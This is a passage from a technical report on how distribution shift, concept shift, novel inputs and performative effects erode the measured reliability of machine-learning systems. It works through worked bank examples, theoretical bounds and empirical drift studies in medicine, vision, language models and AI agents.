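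This can go wrong when a detail unrelated to the filter's errors has changed. Every December payment has a later date than every payment in the old test. A classifier given the date separates the two groups perfectly, so each old payment gets a weight of zero and the estimated error rate is zero. The bank has to leave the date out. Chen and colleagues' method relies on this kind of judgement. Users write yes-or-no rules for the ways they think the data have changed, such as whether a product review contains the word "not", and the program computes weights only from the answers. When the rules fully captured the change, the error of the estimates was up to three times smaller than with standard methods. On one set of reviews, the method closely estimated drops in accuracy of up to 23 percentage points. A fall from five nines to four is only 0.009 points, which is much harder to estimate.

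More details per payment also make the estimate noisier. *Stratified Learning* (2021) warns that the estimate's variance may increase sharply with the number of features. Many of the mathematical guarantees rely on assumptions that avoid this problem. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing work assumes the density ratio either has an upper limit or is known exactly.

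Weighting cannot make up for kinds of payment that were missing from the old test. Suppose the bank has launched a phone app since the test, and 5% of payments now come from it. The old data contain no app payments, so there are no results to weight. All other payments now make up 95% of the total instead of 100%, so each old result gets a weight of 0.95. The estimated error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.095%, and the filter appears to have improved, but only because the calculation leaves out app payments.

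Chen and colleagues call this problem *support shift*. Correct weights average one if nothing is missing, so an average of 0.95 would show that 5% is missing. But analysts often rescale estimated weights to average one, because this makes the estimate more stable, and the rescaling would hide the gap.

Importance weighting by input also assumes that P(y | x) has not changed, which is false after the theft of card numbers. If the bank reweights by input, it will underestimate how much fraud the filter misses, so it has to weight by answer instead.

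### Demands the old test did not contain

For new kinds of demand, the bank has to add a term of its own. If a share v of demands is new and the system fails on a fraction r of them, the error rate becomes

(1 − v) · p + v · r,

where p is the error rate on familiar demands. Take a filter with five nines. If 0.1% of payments are of a new kind and it gets 10% of those wrong, the total is 0.999 × 0.001% + 0.001 × 10%, or 0.011%. That is just under four nines, and ten out of every eleven errors now come from one payment in a thousand. Improving the filter on familiar payments would barely help, since a filter that never erred on them would still have only four nines.

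Estimating r is difficult because the old test contains no information about it. Unless the bank tests the filter on some of the new payments, the only safe assumption is that it fails on all of them, which would leave three nines. That assumption is sometimes accurate. For example, the image classifiers that Jafarzadeh and colleagues studied could not correctly classify a picture from an unfamiliar class.

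The share v can also jump. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, simulated an aircraft that uses a camera to keep to the centre line while it taxis. They exposed it to images from a new airport and, separately, to grainy images like those from a failing camera. Both kinds of image may be unlike anything in the original test. A new airport affects only the flights that use it, so if one flight in 1,000 goes there, v is 0.1%. When an aircraft's camera fails, nearly every image on that aircraft is new, so v is close to 100% for that aircraft. Hindy and colleagues recommend collecting data and retraining for the new airport, and replacing the sensor for the failing camera.

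### Changed answers

As an example of concept shift, suppose the bank decides to block all payments to a group of gambling sites that it used to allow. These payments make up a fraction d of the total, and the filter used to be wrong on a fraction p of all payments. Even if all its old errors were on gambling payments, the filter still allows at least d − p of the total that it should now block, so its new error rate is at least d − p. By similar reasoning, it is at most d + p.

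If the answer changes on 1% of payments, a frozen filter with five nines ends up with an error rate between 0.999% and 1.001%, or two nines. A filter with eight nines would also end up with two. The range is narrow because the filter was so accurate before the change. A filter that was wrong 5% of the time could end up with an error rate between 4% and 6%. The rule follows from the triangle inequality, by which the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) applies the inequality to classifiers, using the rate at which two classifiers disagree as the distance between them.

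The calculation assumes that each input has one correct answer and that the system receives the same inputs before and after the change. It may not apply to a language model that reads the bank's current rules along with each payment, because the model's input changes when the rules change.

If the error rate has already risen, the bank can try to find out which kind of change caused the rise. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) provides a method that needs a modest number of new cases whose correct answers are known. In one example, a model trained on census data from West Virginia predicts whether a person has a job. It is 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland.

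The method splits the nine-point fall into three parts using a *shared distribution*, a population made up mainly of the kinds of people common in both states. The first part is the change in error from West Virginia's population to the shared one, using West Virginia's answers. The second is the change in error from switching to Maryland's answers while keeping the shared population. The third is the change in error from the shared population to Maryland's, using Maryland's answers. The method needs the shared population because nobody can compare the two states' answers for a kind of person who lives in only one of them.

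Each part has a different remedy. If the first is large, Maryland has more of the kinds of people for whom the model already predicted poorly, and the developers can retrain it on reweighted West Virginia data. If the second is large, similar people have different chances of having a job in the two states, so the developers need new data from Maryland or additional facts about each person. If the third is large, they should survey the groups that were rare in West Virginia. Cai and colleagues admit that the division between the first and third parts is somewhat arbitrary. The second part can be large even when no definition has changed, if the states differ in something the data do not record.

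### No knowledge of the change

If the bank cannot say what kind of change has occurred, it can still limit the damage by the size of the change. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes:

TV(P, Q) = max over all sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

Here an outcome is a demand together with its correct answer. The distance is also the smallest share of the old demands that one would have to replace to get the new distribution. The demands on which a system fails form one of the sets A, and the error rate is the probability of that set, so the error rate can change by at most TV(P, Q). This limit assumes nothing about the kind of change, which makes it loose, as a comparison with the earlier results shows.

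| Change | Total variation distance | Highest error rate it allows | Error rate from the specific calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift cards go from 1% to 10% of payments | 9% | 9.1% | 0.84% |
| 0.1% of payments are new, 10% of them fail | 0.1% | 0.101% | 0.011% |
| Correct answer changes on 1% of payments | 1% | 1.001% | 0.999% to 1.001% |

The limit is almost exact for changed answers. It is about ten times too high for the gift cards because it allows for the filter failing on every additional gift-card purchase. The density ratio gave a much better limit of 1%.

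At five nines the error rate is 0.00001, and a total variation distance of 0.00001 could double it. To protect the figure in this way, the bank would have to know the distance to within about 0.00001. Even for the simplest component, the share of gift cards, the bank would have to count about 100 million payments to get a standard error that small if the share is around 1%. It could establish five nines from scratch by testing the system on 300,000 payments and finding no errors, although it would have to check the correct answer for each one.

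Measuring the whole distance is harder still. Ben-David and colleagues note that no finite sample gives an accurate estimate of it for arbitrary distributions. If one compares every detail, two samples of payments from the same week would have almost no payments in common, just like two samples from completely different distributions.

### What unlabelled data can and cannot reveal

Ben-David and colleagues replaced total variation with a distance that can be estimated from samples. They wanted to know when a classifier trained on one source of data will work on another, a problem called *domain adaptation*. Their example is a spam filter trained on existing users' email that must work for a new user.

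They consider a class H of models, such as all those that a certain training method could produce. Any two models in H disagree on some share of the old inputs and some share of the new ones. The *HΔH-divergence*, written d(HΔH), is twice the largest gap between those two shares over all pairs of models. To estimate it, nobody needs to know the correct answers. For every model f in H, the bound is

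R(f, new) ≤ R(f, old) + ½ · d(HΔH) + λ.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on the old and new data that any single model in H achieves. That model is h*. On the new data, f's error rate is at most h*'s error rate plus the rate at which f and h* disagree. That disagreement rate is higher on the new data than on the old by at most half the divergence. On the old data, the disagreement rate is at most the sum of the two models' error rates. Adding these three inequalities gives the bound.

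λ measures whether one model could be right in both places. For the spam filter it is small if the new user and the existing users agree about what counts as spam. If the correct answers are the same and H contains a model that gives them all, λ is zero, as *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes. But λ depends on error rates on the new data, so nobody can calculate it without the new correct answers. With enough of those, the bank could simply measure the filter's error rate.

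In the gambling example, the inputs have not changed, so the divergence is zero. Any single model must be wrong about each gambling payment either before the new rule or after it, so λ is at least 1%. The bound still holds, but almost all of the rise in the error rate is in λ, which cannot be detected from unlabelled payments, however many there are. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) states more generally that bringing two sets of inputs closer together may not be enough if no model does well on both.

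Choosing a different class of models does not solve the problem. A smaller class has fewer pairs of models that can disagree, so the divergence tends to be lower, but the best model in the class may be worse. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) describes this trade-off, in which restricting the class raises the unobserved λ.

The bound explains what a successful transfer depends on, but even with λ at zero it would be useless for certifying high reliability figures. Ben-David and colleagues add a term for the uncertainty in estimating the divergence from samples. For a very simple class of models, with a Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension (a standard measure of complexity) of 10, a million old and a million new payments leave an uncertainty of about seven percentage points. To reduce it to one in 100,000, the bank would need on the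 order of 100 trillion payments of each kind.

*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that guarantees individual answers instead of using an average error rate. It keeps every model in H that fits all the training data and guarantees an answer only where all those models agree. If the correct rule is in H and does not change, a guaranteed answer is right however much the mix of inputs shifts, but the share of demands that get a guarantee can fall. If a bank used such a learner to screen payments for fraud, a change in its payments could leave more of them for clerks to check. The guarantee would fail if the bank changed its definition of fraud.

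### Why high figures are the most fragile

A changed mix multiplies the error rate, so the maximum number of nines lost is the same whatever the system's initial reliability. New demands and changed answers add to the error rate, and the amount they add is no smaller for a system that was more reliable to begin with. The table shows how many nines remain after three changes, assuming the worst case for the first and third.

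| Nines before | Some inputs become 10 times as frequent | 0.1% new demands, 10% of them fail | Answers change on 1% of demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The system with six nines is never worse than the others after the change, so a buyer has no reason to prefer a less reliable one. But the new demands, which barely affect a system with two nines, multiply the failures of the six-nines system by about 100, and the changed answers multiply them by 10,000, so a buyer who paid extra for the fifth and sixth nines loses them in both cases.

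Anyone who claims a high figure is therefore also claiming that the world will change very little. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day. A filter with two nines makes 10,000 errors a day, and another 10,000 would double its error rate. A filter with five nines makes only ten, so its error rate would double if it wrongly blocked ten customers a day at a single new shop.

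## How far error rates have moved in practice

The formulas above give the effect of a change of known size. The size of real changes has to be measured, and nearly all measurements so far are of systems with one nine or less.

### New test sets from the old recipe

For most of the 2010s, researchers compared image classifiers on the same test photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues gathered new photographs, following the original selection procedure as closely as they could. The classifiers they tried were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs. On a new version of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

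Gains on the old test photographs carried over to the new ones in full, and a bit more. If developers had fitted their classifiers to the old photographs over the years, as one might suspect, the gains should have carried over only partly. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. That would make this covariate shift, in which the mix of pictures changes but the classes and the meaning of "correct" stay the same.

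*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later explained most of the 11.7-point fall. Recht's team had matched the new photographs to the old ones by the share of crowd workers who agreed that a photograph showed its label. That share is noisy when only a few workers judge each photograph. The new candidates were on the whole less clear than ImageNet's, so a high score among them was more often luck. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points unexplained. Recht's team had unknowingly produced a noticeably harder distribution than the original, despite taking unusual care to reproduce it.

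### Models that age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, trained four standard kinds of model on a period of data from each of 32 time-stamped datasets in health care, transport, finance and weather, then tested them at later dates without retraining. Quality declined with age in 91% of the combinations of data and model. Some models got worse slowly, while others held steady for a long time and then failed abruptly. Two kinds of model trained on the same data could decline quite differently. The 91% figure can't be used to predict how much worse a particular model will get, and it doesn't cover cases such as malware detection, where opponents are trying to defeat the model.

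Epic, an American maker of hospital record software, sold a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUROC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

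Distribution shift does not explain the whole gap. The hospital and its patients were different, but Wong's team also used a different definition of sepsis, which changes what counts as a failure. The timing of the predictions matters too. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the same model again at the same institution. Its AUROC was 0.87 for predictions from the whole stay, but 0.62 for only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model therefore performed well mainly when doctors no longer needed a warning.

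A study of the US Veterans Health Administration avoids most of these problems, because the same organisation applied the same formula to its patients year after year. The formula estimates each veteran's chance of being hospitalised or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores of about 5.5 million veterans for each December from 2016 to 2020, without changing the coefficients. They found no significant change on any measure between 2016 and 2018.

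During the pandemic, the share of veterans who were hospitalized or died fell from 3.8% for the 2016 scores to 3.0% for the 2020 scores. The score is a percentile, so it still flagged the top 10%. Of the veterans it flagged, 18.3% had one of these outcomes in 2016 and 14.3% in 2020, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms. By Bayes' rule, the lower outcome rate alone would have reduced the 18.3% to about 14.9%, so label shift could explain most of the change. Nineteen of the formula's inputs had also shifted noticeably, including office visits, telehealth and hospital stays. When Kolla and colleagues retrained the formula without the suspect inputs, the drift was no smaller.

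The overall error rate was 10.11% in both years, because false alarms rose from 8.17% to 8.57% of all veterans while missed cases fell from 1.94% to 1.54%. A health service that monitored only accuracy would therefore have seen no change. A formula that never flagged anybody would have had a lower error rate, at 3%. The list of high-risk patients still became less reliable for its users. The Veterans Health Administration uses it to track how many high-risk patients receive palliative care, and among those who did, the share of false alarms rose from 61% in 2018 to 69% in 2020.

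*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) reports a faster decline in four frozen clinical systems, followed for 18 to 24 months in a large health care organisation. The table gives their AUROC before deployment and from the seventh month onwards.

| System | AUROC at validation | AUROC from month 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Diagnosis from laboratory data | 0.84 | 0.82 |
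| Outcome risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 |

In the first six months the ward system still ranked patients almost as well as before, but it was already overestimating their risk. This matters wherever staff act on a fixed threshold, such as "call a doctor above 20%". Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, got worse mainly when more inputs were missing or late, for example because a laboratory value was still pending when the model ran. The patients' demographics had little to do with it. Covariate shift of this kind comes from the hospital's own routines, and comparing patients' ages and diagnoses would not reveal it. However, Kopanitsa is the only author and the systems are anonymous, so others would find it hard to check these results.

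A model doesn't always get worse with age, at least not on every measure. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model that uses emergency triage data to predict which patients will be admitted. Its developers trained it on data from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on the next six years without retraining. Its accuracy was 81.4% on the training years and averaged 83.0% afterwards, though retraining every six months would have raised the later average to 85.9%. But the hospital also needs to know how many beds to prepare, and the average daily error in that prediction rose from 0.04 beds to 7.4. Errors on individual patients had presumably cancelled out in the training data and no longer did.

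### Questions about events after training

A language model learns from text up to a certain date, its *knowledge cutoff*. Users keep asking it about the world after that date, so comparing its error rates on questions dated before and after the cutoff is a natural experiment.

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 had been settled before every model's knowledge cutoff, and about 275 after. The models answered with probabilities, which the team graded by the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Zero is perfect, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The score was 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.26 on the later ones.

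To test whether the later questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues used questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, after the cutoff of GPT-5.1 but mostly before that of DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 and DeepSeek 0.136 (lower is better), although the two did about equally well on questions settled after both cutoffs. DeepSeek did better even when instructed to use only information available before 2023. The low score on old questions therefore came largely from recall of what had happened, which makes it wrong as a measure of forecasting accuracy from the first day of use, even if the world does not change.

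*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) reports that memory of outcomes only partly explains why language models score worse on questions about more recent events. Its benchmark turns each day's news into questions about what will happen, with over 31,000 questions from 2020 to 2024. Over that period, performance dropped by an average of 21.55% on true-or-false questions and 11.33% on multiple choice. Giving the models recent news articles raised their scores, but the downward trend remained. An important caveat is that language models wrote the questions.

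Comparing a model's accuracy before and after its training cutoff partly measures the style of the questions. *Test of Time* (2025) used a language model to write questions about scientific papers from a 26-month period, and eight leading models did no worse on papers published after their cutoffs. When the same papers were turned into fill-in-the-blank questions, the models did worse on the later papers. A decline that others had reported also disappeared when a language model rephrased the questions without changing the solutions. A drop, or the lack of one, therefore means little until somebody has tried a second style of question.

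Several recent results suggest that language models can be quite stable on tasks that depend on general knowledge. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) tests whether models can pick out promising drug targets. Their AUROC changed by −0.007 after the cutoff, with a 95% interval from −0.035 to +0.021. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions whose sources postdated their training, although some of those samples are tiny, with just three questions for GPT-5.4.

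Puzzles provide weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) compares puzzles posted online in 2020 or earlier with 56 posted recently. All nine models did worse on the new ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.7% on the old puzzles and 60.7% on the new ones, while Grok 4.7 scored 56.5% and 32.0%. With so few new puzzles, only the three largest drops were more than twice their standard error. The new puzzles may also be harder, or the models may have seen the old ones during training, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

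All of these tests cover new things. Concept shift, where the answer to an old question changes, seems to be harder for a frozen model. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) cites a test of eight language models on medical questions whose accepted answers change as evidence comes in. The models did much worse when a question needed the current answer, and often gave the outdated one. Older literature is more plentiful in their training data, so learning that data well can lead a model to the wrong answer.

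### Agents under rephrased requests and injected faults

In the most thorough recent study of AI agents, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton deliberately changed the agents' surroundings. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and running code. In the second, τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds, and a program checks whether the final database is correct. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found mistakes in the other 24.

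Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The team then changed one thing at a time:

- GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways that imitate real users, with typos, abbreviations and half-finished sentences.
- A program injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into 20% of the calls that the agent made to its tools.
- The tools changed their formats, so that a field called "flight_number" became "flightNumber", or 14:00 became 2:00 PM.

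The correct result was the same in every case, so all three are covariate shift by design. Robustness is accuracy under the change divided by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1.

Most of these agents coped well with both faults and new formats, despite agents' reputation for being brittle. Their scores were close to 1 on τ-bench and still high on GAIA. Two details of the test make this a little less impressive. According to the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, the test program itself retries a faulty call up to three times, and the retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent therefore sees an error in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%, of its calls, and an agent that makes 20 calls per task sees no errors in about two tasks out of three. Rabanser and colleagues also point out that their format changes leave out many changes that happen in practice, such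 as a move to a new database.

Rephrased instructions caused more trouble, though how much varied widely between models. On τ-bench most of the leading models lost very little accuracy, but on GAIA several lost clearly more. The researchers' explanation is that an airline agent has only a few possible actions, so a slight misreading usually still leads to the right one, while on the open web it can lead to an entirely different search. If so, a company can't assume that an agent will handle loosely worded requests in one job because it does in another.

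The agents' results varied across the five identical runs, even though nothing had shifted between them. To measure consistency, the team calculated (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged this over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a task scores 1, one that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. The averages were low for all 15 models, even though the team had turned off deliberate randomness where the models allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Anyone who tests an agent once in March and once in June will therefore see differences even if nothing has changed, and needs repeated runs on both dates to tell drift from noise.

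Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but the combined reliability score, which excludes accuracy, rose only slightly, and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved more noticeably. The latest leading models commit clearly fewer safety violations, such as refunding the wrong amount, though the team does not count safety in the combined score. Recent models also estimate their overall success rate better, but on GAIA they are no better than older ones at telling which tasks they got wrong.

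Rabanser and colleagues call for developers to repeat tests regularly, with tasks and tools that change as the real ones do, because reliability may otherwise decline unnoticed. Their own study compares models of different ages, so it cannot show how one agent performs as its surroundings change. It also provides little evidence about high reliability, because the task sets are small. By the rule of three, the upper bound on an agent's error rate would be 1.8% if it solved all 165 GAIA tasks and about 11% if it solved all 26 airline tasks.

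### What carries over from old data to new

The classifiers in the ImageNet study all got worse, but they stayed in nearly the same order. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same pattern in many other settings, including satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. When they plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on old data, the points fell close to a straight line. The axes use the probit scale, which converts a percentage into standard deviations of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

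A buyer who has tested a few models on the new data can use the line relating old and new accuracy to predict how another model will do from its old accuracy alone. The best model on the old data will probably still be the best on the new data. But the old figure usually overstates a model's accuracy on the new data, because the line usually runs below the one where the two accuracies are equal.

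Accuracy on old data does not always track accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relation for some artificial distortions of images and for tissue samples from different hospitals. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found data on which the models that did better on the old distribution did worse on the new one, so a buyer who picked the model with the best old score would pick a bad one. This can happen when a model gains accuracy from a clue that is reliable only in the old data, such as the background of a photograph. They suggest that earlier studies missed such cases because of the models those studies compared.

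Some models lie above the line, and the most striking of them learned from very large and varied collections of data. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Without training on ImageNet's examples, CLIP matched an ordinary classifier, ResNet-101, at 76.2% on the original ImageNet test. On the new photographs that Recht's team collected, ResNet-101 fell to 64.3% and CLIP only to 70.1%. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles and in odd places, ResNet-101 scored 32.6% and CLIP 72.3%. When Radford's team adapted CLIP to ImageNet, its accuracy there rose by about nine points but its average accuracy on the shifted test sets fell slightly, so part of its advantage came from not having specialised in the original test.

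The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University published a Stanford team's evaluation of more than 500 vision models. The models recognised animal species, screened medical images for cancer or classified land use from satellite pictures. The team scored them on five measures: accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on slightly different data, recognition of data unlike anything in training, calibration, and resistance to deliberately altered images. Nearly every change to the training improved only one measure. For example, adding edited copies of the training images improved accuracy on slightly different data but did not clearly improve calibration or the recognition of unfamiliar images.

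Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a broad collection of data and then specialises, was the main exception. It improved the reliability measures together and raised the combined score by over 10%, but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar data. With the other changes, improving one measure did little for the rest, so the team concludes that it may also do little for performance in actual use, which nobody measured.

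It is less clear that size helps language models. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) finds that models do worse on French trivia about recent decades and that the drop is smaller for several larger models, but recent questions are also more often about pop culture and news, topics on which the models do poorly anyway. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper about language models trained only on old Polish texts, cites earlier findings that models get worse on text from after their training period and that scale alone does not fix this. These findings are compatible, since a larger model may have learned more about the recent past but still has no information about events after its training cutoff.

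### The cases in nines

The table at the end converts the cases with usable error rates into nines. For the two AUROC figures, a demand is ranking two patients, one with the condition and one without, and the error rate is one minus the AUROC. The table omits the Brier scores because they measure the accuracy of predicted probabilities rather than the number of failures.

Most of the losses are below 0.2 nines, but none of these systems starts much above one nine, and a system that already fails on a quarter of its demands has less than one nine to lose. A better system could lose far more in the same events if they add to its error rate rather than multiply it. The new photographs raised ResNet-101's error rate from 23.8% to 35.7%. A five-nines classifier would lose 0.18 nines if its error rate also rose by a factor of 1.5, but it would be left with less than one nine if its error rate rose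 by the same 11.9 percentage points.

The straight line on the probit scale suggests an answer in between. ResNet-101's accuracy fell by about 0.35 standard deviations on that scale. If a far better classifier fell by the same amount, three nines would become about 2.5, and five nines about 4.35. This is a long extrapolation from models that get a quarter of the pictures wrong, and it would fail if the classifier always got even one new kind of picture wrong.

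| Case | What changed | Error rate before | Error rate after | Nines before | Nines after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, new ImageNet photographs | Mix of inputs | 23.8% | 35.7% | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| CLIP, same photographs | Mix of inputs | 23.8% | 29.9% | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Epic sepsis model, ranking two patients | Hospital, patients and definition of sepsis | 17% to 24% | 37% | 0.62 to 0.77 | 0.43 |
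| Scan-based risk model, ranking two patients | Hospital routines, probably | 14% | 21% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Veterans' risk score, all veterans | Outcome rate and inputs | 10.1% | 10.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Veterans' risk score, flagged veterans only | Outcome rate and inputs | 81.7% | 85.7% | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Hospital admission model, never retrained | Six years, including the pandemic | 18.6% | 17.0% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
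| Claude Opus 5.5, new puzzles | Novelty or difficulty | 33.3% | 39.3% | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Grok 4.7, new puzzles | Novelty or difficulty | 43.5% | 68.0% | 0.36 | 0.17 |

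## When users, opponents or the system itself cause the change

The pandemic would have changed veterans' hospital visits with or without a risk score. An organisation can treat such changes as external events and ask how often they happen and how large they are. That doesn't work when people change their behaviour because of the system. Borrowers pay the interest rate that a model sets for them, staff give more work to an assistant that has done well, and thieves study the fraud filter. In all these cases, the old test data were collected while people were responding to something other than the current system.

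### Predictions that affect their own outcomes

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe this by making the distribution of demands depend on the system in use. In the notation used so far, system f brings about the distribution D(f), and its error rate after deployment is R(f, D(f)). A test before deployment draws its demands from D(g), where g is whatever was in use before. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, split the rate after deployment into two parts:

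R(f, D(f)) = R(f, D(g)) + [R(f, D(f)) − R(f, D(g))].

The test measures the first part. The part in brackets is the effect of deployment, which no sample from D(g), however large, contains.

Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges more interest when its model predicts a high risk of default. The higher interest then makes default more likely. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that 4% of a certain group of borrowers defaulted when everyone paid the same rate. Count every default as a failure. The bank trains a model on these loans, the model predicts a risk of 4% for the group, and the bank starts to charge interest according to predicted risk. If each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the default rate, the new default rate is

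4% + 0.5 × predicted risk = 4% + 0.5 × 4% = 6%.

The failure rate was 4% in the test but is 6% at the bank. When the bank retrains the model on the new loans, the model predicts 6%, the bank raises interest again, and 7% of borrowers default. Each further retraining brings the rate closer to 8%, where the prediction and the outcome agree. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at that point *performatively stable*, meaning no other model would better fit the data that results from its use.

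*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a formula that covers this example. If the default rate is s + β × predicted risk, the stable prediction is s/(1 − β). The table shows what happens when s = 4% and β varies. A negative β might describe a bank that offers free debt advice to risky borrowers instead of charging them more.

| β | Successive predictions | Stable prediction |
|---|---|---|
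| 0.5 | 4%, 6%, 7%, 7.5% ... | 8% |
| 1 | 4%, 8%, 12%, 16% ... | None |
| −0.5 | 4%, 2%, 3%, 2.5% ... | 2.7% |
| −1 | 4%, 0%, 4%, 0% ... | 2%, but retraining never reaches it |

A stable model will pass any check that compares its predictions with outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never contradict the model. But in the first row of the table, defaults have doubled. A model that predicted no risk for anybody would have been wrong, but it would have kept interest at the old rate, and only 4% would have defaulted. A low error rate after deployment can come from what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *learning*, which is fitting the data better, or from *steering*, which is moving people towards a distribution with fewer errors.

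The bank can estimate β from its own retraining. Hardt shows that two rounds are enough if nothing else changes. The predictions went from 4% to 6% to 7%, so β is (7 − 6)/(6 − 4), or 0.5, and the bank can calculate the stable 8% without waiting for it. But if a recession adds one point to the default rate in the second round, the predictions are 4%, 6% and 8%. The same calculation then gives β = 1, and the bank concludes that no stable point exists. Hardt acknowledges that the method fails when the environment drifts for other reasons.

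A small trial is safer, but it doesn't work for every system. A bank could use its model for 1% of loans and compare their default rate with that of the rest, because each borrower responds mainly to his own interest rate. The developer of a traffic app can't do this, because a road that stays clear when the app recommends it to 1% of drivers fills up when the app recommends it to all of them. There may not even be a correct forecast. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case in which the outcome is always the opposite of the prediction, so retraining alternates between two wrong answers forever. But according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had already shown in 1954 that if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will come true after it is published.

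This theory identifies the quantity to measure but doesn't give typical values for it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated credit scoring using real data on borrowers, but they had to assume how borrowers would change details such as their number of credit lines to get a better score.

### Harder tasks as trust grows

Users can also raise a system's failure rate by trusting it with harder questions. Suppose bank staff use a language model to answer questions about the bank's rules. At first, 95% of their questions are simple, and the model gets 0.1% of those wrong. The other 5% are complicated, and it gets 5% of those wrong. By the mixture calculation used for gift cards, the overall error rate is 0.35%. The staff are impressed and start to hand over complicated cases they used to work out themselves, until 40% of questions are complicated. The error rate is now 2.1%, six times as high, although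 the model answers each kind of question as well as before. A manager who sees only the overall rate may conclude that the model has got worse and replace it with a less accurate one.

In this example, complicated cases became eight times as frequent, so the limit based on density ratios would have allowed at most an eightfold rise in the error rate. But nobody knows in advance how much the staff will come to trust the system, and improving the model may increase that trust. Suppose the staff keep handing over complicated cases until they see errors in 2% of answers, which happens when 39% of questions are complicated. If the vendor then releases a version that halves the error rate on complicated cases, to 2.5%, the staff stop at 79%, and the overall error rate is 2% again. The overall rate doesn't reflect the improvement because it depends on how many errors the staff will tolerate.

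These numbers are invented, and real users may notice errors too late or not at all. The remedy is to report a separate error rate for each level of difficulty, along with the current share of questions at each level. The bank can also keep a fixed set of questions and run every version of the model on it to see whether the model or the work has changed.

### Opponents who adapt

Malware detection has the longest public record of how opponents affect error rates. Detectors learn from apps labelled harmless or malicious, and researchers often grade them by the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1, and by 2018 some published scores for Android detectors had reached 0.99.

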